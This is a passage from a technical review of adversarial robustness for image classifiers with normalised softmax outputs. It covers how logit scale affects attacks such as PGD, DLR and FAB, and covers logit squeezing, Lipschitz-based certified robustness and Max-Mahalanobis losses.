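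Xuan and colleagues also combined temperature with adversarial training, applying τ only to the loss on clean images and keeping τ = 1 for the loss on adversarial ones. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at τ = 1 to 48.61% at τ = 50, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 83.75%. This gain is more believable because an adversarial loss at τ = 1 encourages moderate logits on attacked images. But they tested these models only with PGD, so the size of the real gain is unknown.

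### Does choosing a rival make an attack targeted?

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their models have no robustness against targeted attacks. They think the protection comes from an attack having to approach all the wrong classes at once, which a targeted attack doesn't have to do. They also argue that two attacks usually called untargeted are really targeted. The DLR loss automatically selects the highest-scoring wrong class, and they consider FAB, AutoAttack's boundary-projection method, similar. On this view, a model's failure against DLR or FAB would not count against a claim of untargeted robustness.

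A targeted attack is a valid test of untargeted robustness, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label can still aim for a particular class. Robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, regardless of which loss finds it.

The proposed distinction is also hard to make. The C&W loss selects the top-scoring rival class, as DLR does, yet Xuan and colleagues use it as a main test. They also write that untargeted PGD in effect aims at the most error-prone class. At each step, the original version of FAB estimates the distance to every class boundary and moves towards the nearest, rather than choosing a class by score.

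Croce and Hein tested other models and found that targeted APGD-DLR beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the choice of attack hardly mattered for a robust model, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was 44.75% under APGD-CE, 46.03% under untargeted APGD-DLR and 44.28% under the targeted version. If a model's accuracy collapses when the attack targets a specific wrong class, the model was never robust to untargeted attacks, and the earlier attack was too weak.

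### Losses and attacks that ignore the scale

Multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the DLR loss. This can matter a great deal when attacking defensive distillation, an early defence that also trains at a high temperature and then returns to τ = 1. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a model defended this way on 100 MNIST digits at ε = 0.5. Its accuracy was 99% under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-DLR. Running PGD on the logits instead of the softmax output reduced accuracy to 1%.

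An attack that uses DLR can be weak when a model's scores are nearly equal, because the denominator of DLR becomes extremely small. Pintor and colleagues also tested a defence whose scores tend to be nearly equal for unusual inputs. The DLR attack left it with 20% accuracy, while APGD-CE left it with 2%.

A normalised softmax can cause a different problem for the DLR loss if training has spread the classes evenly. An image close to its prototype then has nearly the same cosine with every wrong class. As the correct class's cosine falls, the numerator and denominator of DLR shrink together, so the loss barely increases. It increases mainly when the second-highest cosine rises above the third. With ten evenly spread prototypes, the attack's first step is about 41° off the direct route to the nearest wrong class. Using the difference of two cosines, cos θ_t − cos θ_y for a chosen wrong class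 t, avoids this problem.

For FAB, Croce and Hein proved that the whole algorithm is scale-invariant. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class y and another class l by the surface where

a_l − a_y + (∇ₓa_l − ∇ₓa_y)·(x′ − x) = 0

Multiplying all the logits by c multiplies the left side by c, so the surface doesn't move. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect, because the constant cancels in both differences. The estimated distance to the surface doesn't depend on c either, so FAB picks the same nearest class. The remaining steps project points onto this surface and combine the results, using only geometric quantities. A final search between the original and adversarial images interpolates using a ratio of logit differences, in which c cancels. FAB therefore returns the same image for any c.

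On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a Max-Mahalanobis loss, which a later section covers, accuracy was 90.2% under PGD but 12.9% when the logits were divided by a million before running the same attack. A larger step size reduced this further to 2.5%, so the scale was not the only setting that had weakened PGD. Accuracy under FAB, a different attack, was 0.3%.

Scale invariance doesn't protect FAB from other kinds of gradient masking. One defence in the AutoAttack study makes the gradients very noisy. FAB didn't lower this defence's accuracy from its clean value of 79.28%, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

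### Rescaling the logits in the attack

The simplest remedy is to keep cross-entropy and try several values of c. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) tests GAIRAT this way. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images PGD can fool in few steps. The paper compares GAIRAT with standard adversarial training and with "friendly" adversarial training, which uses the mildest adversarial examples that still fool the model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

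| Training method | Original logits | Logits × 10 in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the logits by 10 turned GAIRAT's seven-point lead into a three-point deficit. Hitaj and colleagues also tried factors from 0.01 to 100 and found that 10 gave the strongest attack on GAIRAT, while the original logits gave the strongest attack on the other two models. More steps would not have revealed this weakness, since even 200 small PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

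They explain the result as a restored gradient, and cite Croce and Hein's experiment as evidence that a larger factor removes zeros from the gradient. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, so their experiment shows that a smaller factor removes the zeros. The failure that occurs at small scales fits GAIRAT better. If GAIRAT's logits were close together, cross-entropy spread the attack over many rival classes, and multiplying the logits by 10 focused it on the nearest one.

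Rounding probably explains why the same factor weakened the attacks on the other two models. After multiplication by 10, a lead of 1.73 in the original logits is enough for p_y to round to 1, which removes the push away from the correct class. No single factor is right for all models, or even for all images.

### Attacking the cosines

Xu, Zhang and colleagues' scale-invariant attack, SI-PGD, replaces the logits with cosines, so multiplying the last layer by a constant does not affect the attack. It applies cross-entropy to s cos θ_k, with s = 15. On each of seven published defences for CIFAR-10, one 20-step run of SI-PGD gave lower accuracy than PGD with the cross-entropy, C&W or DLR loss.

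SI-PGD's advantage over C&W was small, between 0.2 and 1.2 points, and AutoAttack is stronger than SI-PGD. On a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, Xu and colleagues measured 55.27% robust accuracy with SI-PGD, while Croce and Hein measured 53.08% with AutoAttack at almost the same ε.

Xu and colleagues claim that the gradient of SI-PGD cannot vanish. They argue that, in a two-class problem, p_y could approach 1 only if the two cosines differed by an enormous amount, such as 100,000, whereas they can differ by at most 2. As noted earlier, they overlook the case where a feature vector lies exactly on its prototype. They also leave the scale factor s out of the argument, although the attack includes it.

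With s = 15, a difference of 2 in cosine becomes a difference of 30 in the logits, and the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻¹³. In 32-bit arithmetic p_y then rounds to exactly 1, which the proof was meant to rule out. The wrong class's probability remains nonzero, so the gradient doesn't vanish completely. That would require s to exceed about 52. The claim is therefore safe enough at s = 15, but using cosines is not sufficient without a small s.

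Their own experiments show that relying on SI-PGD can lead someone to choose a less robust model. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES plus an extra loss on the scaled cosines. As s rose from 15 to 60, accuracy under SI-PGD increased from 54.77% to 58.47%, but accuracy fell from 50.60% to 49.06% under AutoAttack and from 53.56% to 52.20% under C&W.

SI-PGD adds little against a normalised softmax, because the classifier's logits are already scaled cosines and SI-PGD becomes ordinary PGD with the scale s chosen by the attacker. Xu and colleagues did find signs of a scale effect in hypersphere embedding, a defence proposed by Pang and colleagues. Adding hypersphere embedding to TRADES raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 55.23% to 61.45%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 50.06% to 49.86%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the change in the size of the logits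 may explain the gain under PGD. A later section describes an attack designed for these models.

### Small logits as a substitute for adversarial training

Other researchers made logits small on purpose, hoping to gain robustness without having to generate adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. They reported that pairing only clean images was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. They also proposed logit squeezing, which adds a penalty for large logits to the loss.

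Later that year, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues retrained such models and attacked them with better-tuned PGD (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018). The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3.

| Model | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
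| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, logit squeezing first appeared more robust than adversarial training, with 27.0% accuracy under attack compared with 16.0%. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy fell to 1.7%, below the 6.7% for adversarial training.

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the failure of the weaker attacks to a loss surface with many local maxima, which is a separate problem from scale. With a single rival class, cross-entropy rises whenever that class's logit increases relative to the correct class's, whatever the scale, so rescaling removes no local maxima. The remedy is larger steps and many random starts.

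Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, revived the idea by adding random noise to the training images. They also used label smoothing, which changes the training target from 100% for the correct class to a mixture with the uniform distribution. To explain when small logits should help, they estimated the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns class y into class j by treating the network as linear:

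ε_L = (a_y − a_j) / ‖∇ₓa_y − ∇ₓa_j‖₁

Multiplying the logits by a constant scales their gradients and the gap between them by the same factor, so the ratio of gap to gradient stays the same. Logit squeezing therefore helps only if training shrinks the gradients more than the gap. On MNIST without added noise, training did not do this, and PGD reduced the accuracy of every network trained with logit squeezing or label smoothing to 0%.

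With noise, one squeezed CIFAR-10 network kept 52.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Nine random restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy to 49.86%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues accept that the network is less robust to such strong attacks than an adversarially trained one, but still recommend it for its higher clean accuracy, faster training and resistance to weaker attacks. It kept more accuracy than an ordinary network would, but they did not test it with AutoAttack or with the thousands of restarts that defeated the earlier models.

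Their label-smoothed networks also show signs of the small-scale failure. With 95% smoothing and ten classes, the ideal target is 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each of the others. The correct class's logit then ideally exceeds the others by only 0.42, the same as in a normalised softmax with s = 0.38 and perfectly placed features. Cross-entropy PGD left one such network with 53.93% accuracy, but PGD on the C&W loss left 40.68%. The gap was less than two points for a network trained with weaker noise.

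### Testing a normalised classifier

These failures suggest the following tests for any classifier with a normalised softmax:

1. **Check the gradient before attacking.** Pintor and colleagues compute it on about ten images and treat a single zero gradient as a failure. It is also worth counting how often p_y rounds to exactly 1, because the direction is already wrong at that point.
2. **Vary s in the attack.** The attacker doesn't have to use the value from training. A range such as 1, 5, 15 and 50 covers both failures for most inputs. An image counts as robust only if it withstands the attack at every scale.
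3. **Attack differences of cosines.** Maximise cos θ_t − cos θ_y for each wrong class t in turn, or for the highest-scoring ones if there are many. PGD's steps on this loss don't depend on s. Use several step sizes and many random starts, in case the loss surface has many local maxima.
4. **Run AutoAttack and read its four results separately.** If accuracy is much higher under APGD-CE than under targeted APGD-DLR, the loss is probably hiding adversarial examples. Any accuracy reported under ordinary PGD is then unreliable too.
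5. **Compare with a gradient-free attack.** RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, flags a model if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. The opposite result is weaker evidence. On Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network, an attack that estimates gradients from queries left 54.1% accuracy, although well-tuned PGD could reduce it to 5.0%.

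## Feature length, distance to the decision boundary and certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label a model gives an image. Failed attacks can't prove this. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies at that size, so it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. For a normalised softmax, such a proof requires the length of the feature vector, which the cosines don't include.

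### Distance to the boundary

The distance from a feature vector z to the flat boundary between the correct class y and a rival j is

d_j = ‖z‖ (cos θ_y − cos θ_j) / ‖ŵ_y − ŵ_j‖

The table applies this to two feature vectors with the same direction, using prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a scale of 10.

| z | Length | Cosines | Probability of class 1 | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
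| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.071 |

The classifier is equally confident about both, but the second is ten times closer to the boundary.

The formula for d_j is a special case of one in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) for classifiers that choose the nearest prototype in Euclidean distance. For these classifiers, the distance to the boundary is (‖z − w_j‖² − ‖z − w_y‖²) / (2‖w_y − w_j‖). With unit prototypes, the numerator simplifies to 2z·(ŵ_y − ŵ_j), which gives d_j.

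In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) measured the angles between feature vectors and class prototypes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a standard softmax. Feature vectors were on average 66.8° from the prototype of their own class and 90.0° from the others. If the prototypes had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, a feature vector z at these average angles would be about 0.28‖z‖ from the decision boundary with another class, compared with 0.71‖z‖ if it pointed in exactly the same direction as its own prototype.

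Wang proposes keeping the feature length by scoring classes with the distance ‖z − w_k‖, and argues that a small movement of z changes these distances by a smaller fraction than it changes inner products. But the relative change in one score doesn't determine when the label flips. If all prototypes have the same length, distance and inner-product classifiers have identical boundaries, by the same algebra as on the unit sphere. On a robust ImageNet model, a plain distance-based last layer lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's full method, which also computes new prototypes from each batch of images, raised it to 60.6%.

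### From distance to guarantee

A feature extractor is L-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two images by more than a factor of L:

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Suppose an attacker changes an image by less than d_j/L in ℓ2 distance. The feature vector then moves by less than d_j, so it can't reach the boundary with class j. Taking the minimum over all rivals gives the certified radius:

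r = min_{j≠y} ‖z‖ (cos θ_y − cos θ_j) / (L ‖ŵ_y − ŵ_j‖)

No ℓ2 change smaller than this radius can alter the label. The minimum must be taken over all rival classes, because the class with the second-highest cosine does not always have the nearest boundary. In the three-class example with z = (4, 3), the boundary with class 2 is 0.71 away and the boundary with class 3 is 4 away, so the radius is 0.71 if L = 1 and 0.071 if L = 10.

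Neither the scale s nor a training margin appears in the formula. A long feature vector does not by itself imply robustness, because multiplying the extractor's output by a constant scales ‖z‖ and L equally. Feature length is informative when L is fixed, as when comparing two images in the same network.

A small r doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, since changing the input may not move z straight towards the boundary. The guarantee is also weak against ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to about 55ε. A certified radius of 36/255, a common benchmark, therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes below about 0.65/255, much smaller than the usual 8/255.

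The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and ReLU's is 1. But the product is usually much too large to be useful. For ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists bounds from about 52,500 to 196,000. Even with the smallest bound, certifying a radius of 0.5 would require the feature vector to be about 26,000 from the boundary.

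A tighter estimate would not solve the problem, because ordinary networks really are very sensitive. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at increasing distances from a CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. In a network built to be 1-Lipschitz, the gap shrank slowly enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

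### Normalisation near the origin

The vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart, but their unit-length versions are 1.41 apart, so normalisation increases the distance a thousandfold. This factor grows without limit as the vectors approach the origin, consistent with the 1/‖z‖ in the Jacobian of normalisation. Feature normalisation therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a gap between cosines is not enough to certify robustness. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem in layer normalisation when the variance of its input approaches zero.

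The radius r is still valid because dividing z by its length doesn't change the predicted class, so the proof can use the unnormalised z. It also holds even though the cosines are undefined at the origin, because every boundary passes through the origin and z would therefore reach a boundary no later than it reached the origin.

A lower bound on feature length would make it possible to certify from the cosines alone. Suppose every image, including every perturbed one, has ‖z‖ ≥ ρ for some positive ρ. Replacing z with ρu moves it to the nearest point of a ball of radius ρ, and a projection onto a ball never increases the distance between two points. It follows that

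‖u − u′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ / ρ

so u changes by at most L/ρ times the change in the image. The certified radius is then the formula for r with ρ in place of ‖z‖. It is never larger than r, but someone who sees only the cosines can compute it if they know ρ and L. The bound has to be reasonably large to help. PyTorch's normalisation function, for example, divides by ‖z‖ or 10⁻¹², whichever is larger. That makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but as large as 10¹².

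### Last-layer normalisation

Researchers can build a network with L = 1 by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, typically with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector. Earlier networks of this kind also had an orthogonal last layer, so the class weight vectors had length one and were at right angles to each other. In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argued that this makes it hard to learn many classes, because turning one weight vector forces the others to turn as well. Their last-layer normalisation keeps the unit length but drops the right angles:

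a_k = ŵ_k·z + b_k

Unlike a normalised softmax, this approach keeps the length of z and the biases. The certified radius is the smallest value of (a_y − a_j)/‖ŵ_y − ŵ_j‖ over all rival classes j. Without biases, this equals r with L = 1. The proof uses the gradient of a_y − a_j with respect to the input, which is Jᵀ(ŵ_y − ŵ_j). In a 1-Lipschitz extractor, neither J nor Jᵀ stretches any vector, so this gradient has length at most ‖ŵ_y − ŵ_j‖.

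Singla and colleagues found that the class weights often grew long without the unit-length constraint. They argue that this shrinks the certificates by enlarging the denominator. That explanation is incomplete, since scaling up all the weights and biases equally enlarges the numerator by the same factor. A likelier reason is that long class weights reduce cross-entropy without moving any feature vector further from a boundary. Unit weights prevent this, and fixing L at 1 stops the network from scaling up its features freely.

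The table shows accuracy before and after Singla and colleagues replaced the orthogonal last layer with last-layer normalisation. Certified accuracy is for a radius of 36/255.

| Layers | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.71% → 45.86% | 27.86% → 31.93% | 75.78% → 75.78% | 59.18% → 59.58% |
| 15 | 42.92% → 47.72% | 28.81% → 33.52% | 76.68% → 76.84% | 61.36% → 61.94% |
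| 25 | 43.37% → 46.32% | 28.59% → 32.87% | 75.24% → 76.54% | 60.17% → 61.21% |
| 40 | 41.84% → 42.94% | 28.00% → 29.71% | 71.63% → 74.03% | 54.39% → 58.27% |

Dropping the constraint that class weights be orthogonal raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.71 to 4.71 points across eight network depths. On CIFAR-10 the change was between −0.43 and +1.04 points, except for the deepest network, which gained 3.88. This fits the argument that the constraint is more restrictive when there are more classes. The class weights had unit length both before and after the change, so the experiment does not measure the effect of normalising them.

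Singla and colleagues also encountered the flatness of cross-entropy at small losses, and addressed it by subtracting a multiple of the certified radius from the loss on correctly classified images. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 31.10% to 35.47%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.41% to 76.39%.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

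Certified accuracy has since improved considerably. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, using an optimiser that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. The table compares CIFAR-100 results for their networks, BRONet (a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025), and Singla and colleagues' 20-layer network with all their improvements.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
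|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 47.84% | 34.77% | 23.70% | 15.84% |
| BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the 512-million-parameter network reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 41.2% at 36/255 and, for a separately trained network, 22.4% at a radius of 1. BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 was 40.7% with generated images and 37.6% without.

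The ImageNet network in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) still limits the length of its class weights. Its final linear layer makes each output 1-Lipschitz, so each class's weight vector has a length of at most one.

A certificate is only as reliable as the value of L used to compute it. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a standard way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. They also describe how researchers exploited flaws in one published certifier, which certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out a further problem with rounding, which is that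 a network running in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function. His certifier uses the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error.

### Prototype classifiers with a Lipschitz penalty

*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, ESANN, April 2026) presents a similar guarantee for a network that feeds its features to a nearest-prototype classifier. If the classifier's label stays the same within a distance ε of z, and the extractor is L-Lipschitz around the image, the label stays the same for any change to the image of size up to ε/L. The proof is the same as for r, with a general ε in place of the smallest d_j.

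The prototypes in their classifier can have any length, so its boundaries need not pass through the origin. With unit prototypes, the boundaries would be those of a normalised softmax and the best possible ε would be the smallest d_j. An older and simpler bound for prototype classifiers is half the difference between the distances to the two nearest prototypes. For z = (4, 3) in the two-class example, this bound is 0.11, while the distance to the boundary is 0.71. Voráček and Hein prove that the distance to the flat boundary is always at least as large as the older bound.

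The main difference is how much is known about L. Khalid and Paaßen add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the network if the features move further than the constraint allows for L = 1. Random noise rarely points in the worst direction. Suppose an extractor stretches one direction of a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of 20 and ignores all the others. Its true L is 20, but only about one noise sample in 180 would violate the constraint. The penalty therefore encourages a small L but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem doesn't certify any radius for the trained network.

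Their experiments measured accuracy only under FGSM, where the combination of prototypes and penalty was the most robust of four variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen added PGD and C&W attacks in a follow-up from November 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. On MNIST at ε = 0.20, the combination kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while every model without the penalty lost nearly all of its accuracy. They describe this robustness as empirical rather than certified.

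Voráček and Hein obtained a certificate with normalised features by bounding perturbations in LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares normalised features from a fixed network. They used the same measure to choose the nearest prototype, so the proof needs no Lipschitz constant. Khan and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 results as 80.3% clean and 40.5% certified accuracy. The guarantee covers changes that are small in LPIPS but gives no radius in pixel space.

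### Why ordinary normalised classifiers lack these guarantees

An ordinary normalised softmax has unit prototypes, as Singla and colleagues' networks do, but no small L is known for its extractor. The available bounds for convolutional networks are enormous, so the formula for r gives a radius close to zero. For transformers it gives no radius, because, as Brau and colleagues explain, their attention layers are not Lipschitz at all. A network can still be robust even if nobody can prove it.

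With a 1-Lipschitz extractor, r would be a valid certificate for a normalised softmax, but it would not necessarily be large. The loss is the same for z = (4, 3) and z = (0.4, 0.3), so training on cosines does not directly favour the first, whose radius is ten times larger. With last-layer normalisation, however, the longer vector has the lower loss. Singla and colleagues did not test a version with normalised features, so their certified accuracies don't show how well it would do.

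## Normalised and standard softmax compared without adversarial training

If normalisation alone makes a classifier more robust, the effect should appear in networks trained only on clean images. PGD reduces the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero, so even a small real gain would be easy to see. Researchers have reported large gains from changing the last layer or its loss, but mostly for methods related to the normalised softmax. None of the studies below ran the full AutoAttack on a normalised softmax trained only on clean images, so the argument has to rely on results for those related methods.

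### Early tests of compact features

In another paper from 2017, Ranjan and colleagues argued that their L2-constrained softmax also makes networks harder to attack, because it keeps the features in a bounded region. This claim is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates AutoAttack by three years and a bounded region doesn't limit how quickly a feature vector can change direction when the pixels change.

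Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, tested a similar idea with more attacks. They kept the standard softmax and added a centre loss, which pulls each feature vector towards a learned centre c_y for its class:

L = −log p_y + ½‖z − c_y‖²

Unlike normalisation, the centre loss penalises differences in length as well as in angle. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy without and with this term, averaged over five trained networks.

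| Attack | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.97% → 94.52% | 94.37% → 93.91% |
| FGSM | 68.64% → 74.29% | 55.44% → 69.92% |
| PGD | 0.81% → 29.26% | 0.29% → 23.91% |
| C&W | 0.00% → 59.57% | 0.00% → 0.18% |
| Single-pixel (black-box) | 84.16% → 84.68% | 81.16% → 81.16% |

The C&W results are suspicious because the same loss appears to protect 60% of images on one network and almost none on the other. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally has no perturbation limit, and the paper gives none for the CIFAR tests, so the 59.57% probably counts images for which the search failed to find an adversarial example. The single-pixel attack, which uses no gradient, found essentially no difference between the two losses. It is a weak attack of a different kind, but a gain that appears only under gradient attacks is a warning sign of gradient masking. Agarwal and colleagues also report very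 small p-values, which rule out luck in training the networks but do not address whether the attacks were too weak.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) later found much less benefit in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a centre loss. Under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 4.3% with the centre loss and 3.6% without it.

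### Fixed prototypes as far apart as possible

A designer can also fix the prototypes before training, so that the network learns only the features. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, worked out where to put them. They model the features of each class as a Gaussian with mean μ_k and variance one in every direction. If two classes are well separated, the average distance from a random member of one class to the boundary between them is about half the distance between their means. They define the classifier's robustness as the smallest such average over all pairs of classes.

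Suppose the K centres sum to zero and none is longer than R. A short argument gives the best arrangement:

1. The squared distances between all pairs of centres add up to K Σ‖μ_k‖², which is at most K²R².
2. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2KR²/(K−1).
3. The smallest distance cannot exceed this, so half of it is at most R√(K/(2(K−1))).

Equality holds only when every centre has length R and every pair is equally far apart, which is the simplex arrangement. For ten classes and R = 10, the bound is 7.45. The name "Max-Mahalanobis" comes from Mahalanobis distance, the gap between two clouds of points in units of their spread. The simplex arrangement maximises the smallest such distance.

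Their algorithm builds the centres one coordinate at a time. It starts with (1, 0, 0, …), chooses the coordinates of each new vector so that its inner product with every earlier one is −1/(K−1), and uses one more coordinate to bring its length to one. For three classes, this produces (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Finally, it scales each vector to length R.

The theorem is about distances in feature space, but the attacker's perturbation is limited in pixel space. Doubling R doubles the bound of 7.45, but a network can reach the new centres by doubling its features, which doesn't change any of its adversarial examples.

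The 2018 method trains with cross-entropy on the logits −½‖z − μ_k‖². All the centres have the same length, so the terms ‖z‖² and ‖μ_k‖² cancel in the softmax and leave the logits μ_k·z. The centres μ_k serve as prototypes with fixed directions and equal length, but the feature length is free, so the network can still lower its loss by lengthening z.

### The MMC loss

To remove that incentive, Pang and colleagues dropped the softmax in 2019. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss is a plain regression loss:

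L = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

It trains the network to output a particular point for each class. The other classes do not appear in it, and don't need to, because their centres cannot move. At test time the classifier picks the nearest centre. Expanding the square shows how the loss relates to normalisation:

½‖z − μ_y‖² = ½(‖z‖ − R)² + R‖z‖(1 − cos θ_y)

The first term pulls the feature length towards R, and the second pulls the angle towards zero. MMC therefore encourages features to have constant length, while a normalised softmax enforces this by dividing each feature by its length.

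Pang and colleagues expect robustness because of sample density. They start from a 2018 theory by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs many more training examples than ordinary learning. Collecting more images is expensive, but a loss can pack the features of existing images closer together. In their analysis, softmax losses tend to spread well-classified features over an ever larger region, whereas under MMC the features become denser as the loss falls. However, packing features tightly does not limit how far a small pixel change can move one of them. A network could map every clean training image of a class to the same point and still map slightly altered images elsewhere.

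The reported results were still strong. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255 for ResNet-32 networks trained without adversarial examples.

| Training loss | Clean | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Softmax with fixed simplex prototypes | 92.4% | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| MMC, simplex centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |

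On CIFAR-100, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 23.4% with MMC and 8.0% with the standard softmax. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change that C&W needed to cause an untargeted error was 0.17 with MMC, up from 0.07 with the standard softmax.

Pang and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking. They replaced cross-entropy in the attacks with the MMC loss, and ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. Accuracy under SPSA was 57.0% with 128 points per step, 41.0% with 4,096 and 37.0% with 8,192. They took this fall towards the PGD figure as evidence that the robustness was genuine. But two attacks that optimise the same poor objective can give similar accuracies that both overstate robustness.

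The untargeted objective had such a flaw. It maximises ‖z − μ_y‖², and the expansion above shows that stretching z beyond length R increases this quantity without changing z's direction. An attack can therefore increase its loss without changing the predicted label. The results at ε = 16/255 fit this explanation. After 50 steps, accuracy was 13.4% under targeted PGD and 17.5% under untargeted PGD, even though an untargeted attack has the easier task.

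### What a better attack left

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated the MMC network as one of their thirteen defences. They first looked at its logits and found the largest near 0 and the others near −200. The numbers make sense if the logits are negative squared distances, because two of the ten centres are √222 apart when R = 10. For features of length 10, these logits are

−‖z − μ_k‖² = 200 cos θ_k − 200

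The constant cancels in the softmax, so the network behaves like a normalised softmax with a scale of 200. For an image close to its class centre, the network then assigns each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, so the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so scale was not the whole problem. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax from the attack as well. For each wrong class i in turn, they minimised

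‖z − μ_i‖²

Accuracy fell to under 0.5% at ε = 0.031, which is almost equal to the 8/255 used in the original tests. This agrees with FAB's result on a similar network.

Pang and colleagues had used the same targeted objective and measured 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The main difference seems to be the number of targets. If attacks on nine targets each failed on about 27% of images, independently of one another, fewer than one image in 100,000 would survive all nine. Real failures are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but trying a second or third target clearly helps the attack.

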